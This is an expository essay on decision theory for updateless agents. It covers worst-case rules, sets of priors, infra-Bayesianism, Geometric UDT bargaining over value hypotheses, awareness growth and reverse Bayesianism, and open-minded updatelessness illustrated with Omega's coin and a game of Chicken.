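Suppose the agent has no idea how likely Omega's coin was to land heads, so the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. *Maximin*, which is minimax applied to payoffs instead of losses, chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff. A policy's *regret* in a given world is how much less it earns than the best policy for that world. *Minimax regret* chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

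| Policy | Payoff if heads is certain | Payoff if tails is certain | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | −$100 | $100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

The table covers only the extreme chances because the worst cases always occur there. Maximin refuses to pay, and minimax regret pays.

The maximin agent acts as if its prior already included the information that the coin landed tails. People who think the agent should pay wanted to avoid this, so maximin seems a poor rule for them. Under minimax regret, the agent pays, and the rule doesn't require a probability for heads.

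Lizard World reverses the comparison. In it, lizards pay $10 billion to anyone whose policy is to burn $1,000 on arriving on Earth. The worst payoff is −$1,000 for burning the money and $0 for keeping it, so a maximin agent keeps it. The worst regret is $1,000 for burning it and $10 billion for keeping it, so a minimax regret agent burns it. An agent that maximises expected utility would keep the money if it thought Lizard World improbable enough. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so an agent using it burns the money however improbable Lizard World is, unless someone leaves that world off the list of worlds to consider. Deciding which worlds to list is then as hard as choosing a prior.

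A worst-case rule can also choose beliefs directly. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, treats picking a prior as a decision in which only accuracy matters. The decision rule can't use probabilities, since the agent doesn't have any yet. Maximin then requires a uniform prior, because any other prior gives some world less than an equal share and is less accurate than the uniform prior if that world is the real one. A uniform prior gives each side of Omega's coin a probability of 1/2, so an updateless agent with that prior pays, whereas an agent that applies maximin to money refuses.

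Pettigrew thinks rationality permits less caution. A more adventurous rule gives weight λ to the best case and 1 − λ to the worst. With n worlds, it still requires the uniform prior if λ is at most 1/n. If λ is higher, you pick any world, give it probability λ, and divide the rest equally among the others. With three worlds and λ = 3/4, for example, you could assign the probabilities 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8 in any order. For Omega's coin, someone with λ = 0.995 may set the probability of heads at either 99.5% or 0.5%. An updateless agent would pay with the first prior and refuse with the second, and Pettigrew's rule permits both.

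### Guarantees over a set of priors

Designers may be able to bound a probability without knowing its exact value. If they are confident that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, they can apply maximin to the set of priors in that range. Paying is then worth at least $3,940 in expectation, so the agent pays. It would pay for any set whose lowest chance of heads is above 1/101.

With a set of priors, committing in advance can matter even when there is no predictor. Grünwald and Halpern (2011) give an example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, which we restate here in terms of weather. It rains on two days out of three. Each morning a light is on or off, and you have no idea how the light is related to the rain. You lose 1 point for a wrong forecast.

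Before you see the light, the policy with the best guarantee is to forecast rain every day, with an expected loss of 1/3. Once you see that the light is on, the chance of rain can be anything from 0 to 1 across the distributions in your set. The best guarantee then comes from tossing a fair coin to choose your forecast, with an expected loss of 1/2. The same happens if the light is off, so you know in advance that you will abandon your plan for a worse one.

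With a single prior, choosing a policy in advance and choosing an act later give the same answer in ordinary problems like this one. With a set of priors, the two can disagree. Grünwald and Halpern explain the disagreement by imagining a bookie who picks a distribution from the set to hurt you. The plan made in advance is right if the bookie has to pick before the light comes on, and the later choice is right if the bookie can pick afterwards.

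They also prove that the two choices can be made to agree if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that combining any member's probabilities for the light with any members' chances of rain given the light always gives another member of the set. In the weather example, though, adding the missing combinations would give you every possible distribution, so you would lose the knowledge that it rains on two days out of three.

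Another of their results matters more for an agent that commits in advance. When there are finitely many observations, outcomes and acts, some weighted mixture of the distributions in the set is a least favourable prior, and the minimax policy maximises expected utility under it. An agent that starts with a set and plans for the worst case can therefore act like an updateless agent with one particular prior. That prior depends on the set and the payoffs, so it can change from one decision problem to another.

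*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators are developing, uses sets like these in learning. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions (in a slightly generalised form), and the agent has a prior over hypotheses. To evaluate a policy, the agent finds the policy's lowest expected utility within each set, then averages these values over the hypotheses. This helps when the world is too complicated for the agent to describe in full. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, discusses a stream of bits in which the agent can learn to predict the even bits but not the odd ones. An ordinary prior might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses, and would then give probability zero to a stream in which a third of them are ones. A hypothesis that is a set can include every possible distribution over the odd bits.

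In an earlier interview with AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that the theory solves problems such as counterfactual mugging. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of the utility it expects in the branches that its observations have ruled out, so its later choices can fit its original plan. But whether it pays Omega still depends on its hypotheses. It pays if they describe the coin as fair. If its only hypothesis is a set in which the chance of heads can be anything, it refuses, as any maximin agent would.

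Kosoy is also working on how several such agents would deal with each other. In the comments under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy describes agents that first aim for their best possible payoff, then gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee what its members demand. Each agent should end up with at least its maximin payoff. How much more it gets depends on how quickly it lowers its demands, which can depend on its prior.

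### Hypotheses that bargain

Maximin considers only the worst-off world, and expected utility can sacrifice one hypothesis completely for another. Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, proposes something in between:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses, for example about what humans value.
2. Work out what an updateful agent would do. This policy, δ₀, is the fallback.
3. Among the policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback, choose the one with the largest product of gains.

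If u_h(δ) is the expected utility of policy δ when hypothesis h is true, the product is

$$\prod_h\big(u_h(\delta)-u_h(\delta_0)\big).$$

John Nash proposed this formula in 1950 for people dividing the benefits of a deal. No one negotiates here, but the formula treats each hypothesis as a party that can refuse any deal worse than the fallback. (The condition in step 3 is necessary because, as a commenter pointed out, two losses also have a positive product.)

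Demski's main example is the AI that should make either rainbows or puppies and will find out which. In the first version, the values are ordinary. In the second, they are *nosy neighbours*, meaning they also cover what the AI would have made in the other world.

| Policy | Ordinary values: rainbows correct | Ordinary values: puppies correct | Nosy values: rainbows correct | Nosy values: puppies correct |
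|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the right thing in each world | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| Make the wrong thing in each world | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

The fallback is to make the right thing in each world. With ordinary values, neither hypothesis can do better than that, so there is nothing to bargain over. An ordinary updateless agent would choose the same policy.

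With nosy values, an ordinary updateless agent always makes rainbows. The bargain rules this out because it would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of 90. In fact no policy can improve on the fallback for one hypothesis without hurting the other, since every policy in the table, and every random mixture of them, satisfies

$$\frac{u_{\text{rainbows}}}{200}+\frac{u_{\text{puppies}}}{180}=1.$$

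The fallback is already efficient, so it stands. The AI makes puppies if it learns that puppies are correct.

Bargaining changes the policy when both hypotheses can gain from a trade. Suppose the rainbow world is a good place to make puppies and the puppy world is a good place to make rainbows, so that making the wrong thing in each world is worth 150 to both hypotheses. The fallback is still worth 100 to one and 90 to the other, so switching gains them 50 and 60. The product of these gains is 3,000, the highest available, so the AI switches.

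Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, which is a reason not to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, even if that seems easier. For example, someone who cares about patterns in the Game of Life whether or not any computer is running them has nosy values. Nosy values also don't require other worlds to exist. A detailed simulation of the rainbow world inside the puppy world would be enough, as would mathematical facts that describe the rainbow world.

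Demski expects the method to work for uncertainty about the correct prior as well. It would stop the AI from handing over $100 in a world where P₂ is our prior to benefit a world where P₁ is our prior. It would also stop an agent from burning $1,000 for the lizards, because the deal would make the agent worse off under the hypothesis that it lives on Earth.

Unfortunately, it can stop the agent from paying Omega for the same reason. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers the whole problem, including a fair coin, paying gains $4,950 on average under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. The result depends on how someone divides the prior into hypotheses, which the prior doesn't determine.

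To reduce this kind of dependence, Demski suggests weighting hypotheses by their probability. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses can divide a gain of 90. The product of their gains is largest when each gets 45. If you split one hypothesis into two identical halves, the product counts its gain twice, and its share rises to 60. Weighting raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability, which brings the share back to 45. But this doesn't help with Omega, because the tails hypothesis can still refuse, however small its weight.

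### Paying Omega twice out of five

A footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* reaches a different answer by using a different fallback. The agent starts with $500, and Omega will come five times because of the same coin toss. If the heads and tails worlds fail to agree, each ends up with $0. The product of gains is then the product of the agent's final amounts of money in the two worlds.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product |
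|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. This is a compromise between an ordinary updateless agent, which would pay all five times, and an updateful one, which would never pay. It may match the intuition that paying once is reasonable but paying forever is foolish.

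The compromise depends entirely on the fallback of $0. With the updateful fallback from *Geometric UDT*, the tails world keeps its $500 if there is no deal, and the agent never pays. The $0 fallback is hard to justify, because it makes the tails world lose that $500 when there is no deal. Demski offered the calculation only as a toy example and admitted that the heads world has nothing to give the tails world in return.

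A larger deal could benefit both hypotheses. Suppose a second predictor makes the same offer with heads and tails reversed. An agent that pays both predictors ends up $9,900 ahead in either world, so it pays even with the updateful fallback.

### The honest prior and the fair prior

An agent that bargains still maximises expected utility, but under a different prior. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its utility under each hypothesis on a separate axis. If the agent can randomise between policies, the points fill a convex region. An efficient policy lies on the outer edge of this region, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives a weight for each hypothesis. With these weights as the prior, no policy has a higher expected utility than the efficient one.

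Wald's *complete class theorems* extend this reasoning to much more general problems. Statisticians call Pareto optimal policies *admissible*. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) explains that the theorems need strong assumptions about compactness and continuity to guarantee that every admissible policy is best under some prior. Without those assumptions, an admissible policy may not be best under any proper prior. One example is estimating a single unknown mean by its measured value. The paper proves a version that needs none of those assumptions, provided the agent can randomise. This version allows priors with infinitely small weights, and every admissible policy is then at least as good as any other ordinary policy under some prior that gives every world a positive weight.

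Demski calls the agent's actual beliefs the *honest prior* and the weights that justify the bargain the *fair prior*. In the five-round mugging, the honest prior gives heads a probability of 1/2. Each payment gains $10,000 after heads and costs $100 after tails, so the fair prior gives heads 1/101. The best policy would be to pay all five times at any higher probability and never to pay at any lower one. With the nosy values, the honest prior gives rainbows 1/2 and the fair prior gives them 9/19 (about 0.474).

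In both examples, the fair prior makes all the policies in the table equally good. Paying Omega twice is a best policy under a 1/101 probability of heads, but so is paying five times. Designers who gave an ordinary updateless agent only the fair prior could still get an AI that always makes rainbows. They would also have to tell it how to break ties, which requires the result of the bargain. The complete class theorem therefore shows that the bargain is consistent with expected utility, but not that a prior can replace it.

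### Objections to the bargain

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that if the nosy values are as Demski describes them, the AI should always make rainbows. Under either hypothesis, it doesn't matter which world the AI is in, so there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are easier to make.

Demski replied that this would be right if an even mixture of rainbows and puppies were the best description of what people want. But if people have definite values and don't know which, Demski argued, they should look for a policy that is good by their true values, whatever those are, and Geometric UDT is known to be better by that standard. That claim is too strong for this example, because if rainbows are correct, the bargain is worth 100 and always making rainbows is worth 200. The bargain is better only if puppies are correct, when it is worth 90 and always making rainbows is worth 0.

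The bargain guarantees that neither hypothesis ends up with less than an updateful AI would have given it, but it gives up 100 if rainbows turn out to be correct. Someone who trusts the honest prior has no reason to accept that loss, but someone who fears being completely ignored by a powerful AI might accept it gladly. The table also supports the commenter, because under the nosy values, making the wrong thing in each world is exactly as good as making the right thing. Demski's reply doesn't address this. If it seems absurd, the values in the example may not be what people have in mind when they say they want an AI to learn what they care about.

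Another commenter suggested changing the AI's goal so that it tries to match the values it finds in its own world rather than satisfy them across all possible worlds. This would turn the second version of the example into the first, but it would give the AI the wrong goal if human values are nosy.

Demski raises a different problem, which affects even hypotheses that could all gain from a deal. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, whatever is good according to one is equally bad according to the other, so a policy that hurts neither must leave both where they were. Their gains are then zero, which makes the whole product zero. In the example where both worlds benefit from switching, adding such a pair changes the product from 50 × 60 = 3,000 to 50 × 60 × 0 × 0 = 0. The fallback also scores zero, so the formula gives the agent no reason to switch.

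With a single pair, the agent could leave the two opposites out of the product and still require that neither loses. If the hypotheses are so varied that each has an exact opposite, no policy can help one hypothesis without hurting another, and the agent is left with the updateful policy. Demski expects this to be common when designers use machine learning to generate the hypotheses. One possible remedy is to bargain only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, large enough to include human values with very high probability. To choose that coalition, the designers would first have to use the honest prior to decide how probable each hypothesis is.

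## Revising the prior when new possibilities come into view

Every method of choosing a prior so far needs someone to list the possible worlds, except for universal priors, which no program can calculate. The list may leave out a world because nobody thought of it. Philosophers call it *awareness growth* when someone conceives of a possibility that the prior did not contain.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two kinds of awareness growth with an example about a cinema. In it, you expect tonight's film to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If you realise that it could also be a drama, you have added a possibility, which is an *expansion*. If you realise that the language could be easy or difficult, you have divided your old possibilities more finely, which is a *refinement*.

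Conditioning can't add a new possibility to a prior. If your probabilities for a thriller and a comedy add up to 1, Bayes's rule keeps that total at 1, which leaves no probability for a drama. An updateful agent can revise its posterior to include the drama and continue, but an updateless agent has to decide whether to reconsider a policy it chose before it knew what the possibilities were.

### Alice and the crazy predictor

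Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study this problem in a version of Chicken. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but already knows her whole policy. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if neither swerves and they crash.

A normal predictor dares if it foresees that Alice would swerve in response, and swerves if it foresees that she would dare. Alice's best policy against it is therefore to dare whatever it does. A "crazy" predictor dares whatever Alice's policy is. It needn't be irrational, since it might prefer a crash to giving way, or have committed itself because of some idea of fairness. If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, Alice's two main policies are worth

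$$U(\text{always dare})=-10p,\qquad U(\text{swerve when dared})=-1.$$

With the second policy, she loses 1 against either type, because a normal predictor foresees that she will swerve and so dares her. She should swerve when dared if p is above 1/10.

Now suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to Alice. She adopts the policy of always daring and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it dares. She had given this observation a probability of zero, so updating by Bayes's rule would mean dividing zero by zero. She thinks of crazy predictors only after seeing the predictor dare.

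A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its plan. This doesn't always make sense, because the new idea may be a rule that makes the planned act impossible, and then the agent needs another plan. An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what prior it should have had at the start over all the possibilities it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy under that prior, choosing only among policies consistent with its past actions.

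Open-mindedness is not the same as updating. The table gives the value of each agent's policy under the revised prior.

| Agent | When dared | Value if p = 0.05 | Value if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares | −0.5 | −5 |
| Open-minded | Dares if p = 0.05, swerves if p = 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Updateful | Swerves | −1 | −1 |

With p = 0.05, open-minded Alice dares even though she knows she will crash. A normal predictor would have swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy. She dares because the same policy makes a normal predictor swerve, and her prior makes a normal predictor more probable. Her observation gave her a new possibility to consider, but she doesn't use the observation as evidence about which possibility is true.

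### Committing early and being exploited

Alice could try to think of every possibility before committing, but in Chicken she would risk losing the advantage of committing first. This can lead to a *commitment race*, in which agents commit before they have thought carefully. Macé and colleagues, who take the idea from the LessWrong post *The Commitment Races problem*, worry that early advanced AI systems could make catastrophic commitments this way.

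Open-mindedness reduces this pressure. An agent can commit early to following whatever policy it should have chosen, and work out later what that policy is. But others can take advantage of its willingness to reconsider.

Suppose Alice's revised prior puts p at 1/2 once she thinks of crazy predictors. A normal predictor can foresee that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So it dares, and Alice gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if an adversary does best by expanding the agent's awareness and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have with its old policy.

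Alice can avoid being exploited only by always daring, which is worth −5 under her revised prior. No policy in this game is both *ex ante* optimal and unexploitable, so an agent can't always have both properties. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that is open-minded except when this would let others exploit it, and in this game that agent always dares. They prefer *ex ante* optimality because Alice endorses her revised prior, and an unexploitable policy can be bad under it.

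That seems the better choice here. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and put p at 1/2, she would have planned to swerve, and a normal predictor would have dared. She loses no more by discovering the possibility late than she would have by knowing about it from the start.

Revising the prior when new possibilities come into view doesn't end commitment races. If behaving strangely makes others give strange behaviour a substantial prior probability, agents have a reason to adopt strange commitments early, so that others will make allowances for them. How well this works depends on the weight open-minded agents give to new possibilities.

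### How probable should a new possibility be?

Macé and colleagues leave open how Alice should choose her revised prior. In an example they call unrealistic, she treats every type of predictor she can think of as equally likely. With two types, p is 1/2, so she swerves.

Suppose she then notices that normal predictors come in ten varieties, which predict by different methods but behave identically. She now counts eleven types, so p falls to 1/11. Always daring is worth −10/11, or about −0.91, so she goes back to daring, even though she has learned nothing about how common crazy predictors are.

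Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, gives a similar example. You think your friend Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, so you give each a probability of 1/3. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, and you give each of the four positions 1/4. Pettigrew thinks this could be reasonable, because you would have done the same if you had known about all four positions from the start. Such a change is harder to defend in Alice's case, where her decision whether to risk a crash depends on how finely she describes predictors that all behave alike.

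Macé and colleagues suggest a slightly more realistic approach, in which Alice considers what sorts of evolutionary process might have shaped her opponent and how often each would produce a crazy opponent. This gives her a reason for her value of p, but she then has to decide how much of what she knows about those processes belongs in her prior.

The best-known rule for awareness growth tries to change as little as possible. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the ratios between old probabilities. Let P be the old probabilities and P⁺ the new ones. In Steele and Stefánsson's version, any two simple, incompatible propositions A and B that already had positive probability must satisfy

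$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If you thought a German film twice as likely as a French one, you should still think so after dramas occur to you.

This rule would stop Alice from changing her mind when she divides the normal type into ten varieties, because the ratio between normal and crazy would have to stay the same. But the rule allows any initial value of p, because there was no ratio to preserve when only normal predictors had occurred to her. If she sets p by giving each new possibility an equal share, her decision depends on the order in which ideas occur to her.

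| What occurs to Alice | Normal predictors | Final value of p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy predictors, then the ten varieties | 1/20 for each variety | 1/2 | Swerve |
| The ten varieties, then crazy predictors | 1/11 for each variety | 1/11 | Dare |

In both cases she ends up aware of the same eleven types and has the same evidence. The prior she should have had at the start can't depend on which idea came to her first. Such dependence would also be dangerous, because an opponent could choose her policy by choosing what to bring to her attention and when.

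### Counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism

Steele and Stefánsson argue that keeping the old ratios isn't a general requirement of rationality. Suppose your partner claims to be working late, but you see her entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. This should make an affair less probable relative to friendship, even though you had already considered both possibilities.

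A refinement can have the same effect. Suppose you thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. Then it occurs to you that the film's language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so you give easy language a probability of 0.8. You associate easy language with thrillers, so you give a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

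One way to defend reverse Bayesianism is to divide such changes of mind into two steps, awareness growth and then ordinary conditioning. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a model that separates the two, and reverse Bayesianism holds in it when there is nothing to condition on. Steele and Stefánsson reject two-step accounts of their own examples because they think the second step would be an odd, spontaneous piece of learning that is hard to justify.

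This disagreement matters in practice for an open-minded updateless agent, which revises its prior when its awareness grows but not when it gets evidence. If the shift from 0.5 to 0.62 comes entirely from awareness growth, the agent's new prior for a thriller is 0.62. If the shift comes from evidence, the prior stays at 0.5. An agent that can't tell which of these happened doesn't know which prior to use.

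Mahtani (2020) gives a different kind of counterexample in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a probability of 1/2 each. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires "the landlord", "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay equally probable. The singer must be either the landlord or a tenant, so all three probabilities stay at 1/2, and the other tenant gets zero.

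In earlier work, Steele and Stefánsson limited the rule to pairs that the new possibility doesn't help decide between, for example because it is incompatible with both. This works in the shower case. The landlord and Bob stay equally probable, but the probability of "a tenant" can rise, so you could give each of the three people a probability of 1/3.

The limited rule gives the wrong probabilities in a simple coin example. You know that a ten-pence coin is fair, and you think its tails side always shows a lion. You then find out that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so under the rule they must stay equally probable. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.1, they get 0.45 each. But the coin is fair, so heads should have stayed at 0.5 and only the lion should have lost probability.

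Such a mistake could change how an agent responds to Omega. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the coin lands tails, and pays $110 if it lands heads, but only to an agent that would pay after tails. If the agent's prior for heads is 0.5, the policy of paying has an expected value of $5. If the prior is 0.45, the expected value is −$5.50, so hearing about an engraving would lead the agent to refuse.

Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction will save the rule, because the shower and the coin have the same formal structure but require different answers. The two cases differ in your attitude to the new possibility before you thought of it. In the coin case, you were already disposed to count any unfamiliar design on that side as tails.

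Pettigrew finds even less to constrain the new probabilities. He took six Bayesian arguments for conditioning on new evidence and tried to extend them to awareness growth. Some of the extended arguments imposed no constraints, and others imposed implausibly strict ones. An intermediate constraint was that your present probabilities must be a weighted average of those you might come to have, which excludes very little. For example, you could raise the probability that Jan is on the right from 1/2 to 7/12 just because you had thought of two kinds of left-winger, provided you would have lowered it to 5/12 on thinking of two kinds of right-winger.

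In Pettigrew's view, awareness growth can mean that you are no longer bound by some of your old probabilities. You can then choose new starting probabilities over the larger set of possibilities and update them on all your evidence. An open-minded updateless agent also chooses new starting probabilities but doesn't update them. Alice could choose p = 0.05 or p = 0.5, and her choice would determine whether she crashed.

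### Leaving room for the unknown

Alice might not have to start again if she had reserved some probability in her prior for "something I haven't thought of". Philosophers call this a *catch-all* hypothesis. When a new possibility occurs to her, she can take its probability out of the catch-all and leave the rest of her prior unchanged.

Many philosophers consider catch-alls defective because there seems to be no principled way to assign a probability to such a vague hypothesis. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all makes sense from the agent's point of view. To define "everything else", the agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which it lacks.

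de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls as part of orthodox Bayesianism. In the orthodox theory, the complete set of possibilities never changes, because what is necessarily true never changes. Suppose you are given a wrapped book and know only of novels and poetry. When you hear about short stories, you learn to pick out part of what was always covered by "neither a novel nor poetry". Every expansion is then really a refinement, and awareness grows as you get better at telling possibilities apart. De Canson argues that the critics have given no good reason to reject theories that need catch-alls.

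This view suits an updateless agent well, because such an agent could in principle keep a single prior for its whole life. The agent still has to choose a probability for the catch-all. If Alice gives the catch-all a probability of c, she can never give crazy predictors more than c. With c = 0.05, she dares no matter what occurs to her later. With c = 0.3, she can give crazy predictors any probability up to 0.3, so her choice depends on whether she gives them more or less than 1/10.

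She can also use the catch-all before she has thought of crazy predictors. If c is 0.3 and she guesses that half of the opponents she can't imagine would dare regardless, she should already plan to swerve. This is a sensible precaution against committing too early. But she has to guess how opponents she can't describe will behave, and it is hard to see what would make one guess better than another.

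### New hypotheses that fit the old data

An agent's predictions may not approach the truth if new hypotheses keep arriving, even with a sensible catch-all. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, examined several proposals for learners who add hypotheses as they go. They found that the learner's predictions are certain to approach the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, provided that only finitely many hypotheses ever arrive. Otherwise this guarantee can fail, even if every new hypothesis has to take its prior probability from a limited catch-all.

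The trouble comes from hypotheses that someone has constructed to fit the data so far. Suppose a coin is fair, and the fair-coin hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. The first newcomer gets half of the remaining 1/2, the second gets half of what is left, and so on, so the fifth gets 1/64. It arrives after 20 tosses and gives the exact sequence of results a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gave it 2⁻²⁰. The posterior odds in favour of the newcomer are then

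$$\frac{1/64}{(1/2)\times 2^{-20}}=2^{15}=32{,}768.$$

If the new hypothesis gives the next toss a 90% chance of heads, the learner will now expect heads with a probability of about 0.9. Further tosses will reveal the mistake, but another hypothesis of the same kind can cause it again later, and this can repeat forever.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy stops new hypotheses from getting credit for old data. The learner treats each new hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability as the learner did, so only the hypothesis's later predictions can change its probability. This restores convergence, but even a theory that really explains an old puzzle gets no credit for it.

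An open-minded updateless agent needs a similar safeguard. Without one, it would make the same bad predictions as the learner in ordinary problems. In Omega's problem, it could also change its prior in response to evidence without noticing. After seeing tails, it might consider for the first time that the coin was bound to land tails. If its revised prior gave this possibility a probability above about 98%, the probability of heads would fall below 1/101 and the agent would refuse to pay. It would in effect have updated on tails while treating the change as awareness growth.

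### Would an agent keep such a rule?

An open-minded agent might prefer to bind itself to a fixed policy while it can. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons to do so. Staying open-minded might take more computing power. The agent might fear that it will later have beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Or others might respond differently to a closed-minded agent, for instance because its policy is easier to simulate, which makes its commitments more effective.

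In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues sketch proofs about when updateless agents would leave their own decision rule unchanged. One proof covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the environment is *fair*, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. The two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

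Such an agent makes all its choices in one calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it will make later. Demski and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that chooses one act at a time and doesn't know in advance what it will do, but their proof needs much stronger assumptions. Each act of rewriting can change only one future response, and the agent's separate choices must not interfere with each other. The agent must also be able to judge the value of a future choice without knowing what the choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

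These theorems all use one fixed prior, so they don't show that an agent would keep a rule for revising it. They also don't cover Macé and colleagues' point about simulation, because an environment that responds to how easily others can simulate an agent isn't fair in this sense.

Demski and colleagues recognise that a fixed prior is a problem for agents with limited computing time, whose early beliefs may be close to arbitrary. They would like such an agent to behave as if it had updated unless there is a good reason not to. Their example is a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent watches some practice tosses, and then Omega makes the real toss. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

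Suppose ten practice tosses all land heads. The probability of another heads is 11/12, just above 10/11, the point at which paying stops being worthwhile. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those ten heads, the best policy is to refuse. If Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice, the best policy is to pay no matter how the practice tosses land. The agent therefore uses the evidence exactly when Omega takes it into account in its prediction. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get the same behaviour from an agent that is still working out the consequences of its beliefs.

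Alice's case shows why an agent might not keep an open-minded rule. Suppose she suspects, before the game, that there are opponents she can't yet imagine who would dare whatever she does. She gives them a probability of c and expects to swerve if she becomes aware of them. Staying open-minded is worth −1, because a normal predictor will then dare. Binding herself to always dare is worth −10c, so she does this if c is below 1/10, even if the prior she would have adopted later puts p at 1/2, under which always daring is worth −5. She has to use her current prior to decide whether to leave it open to correction, even though that prior may need correcting.
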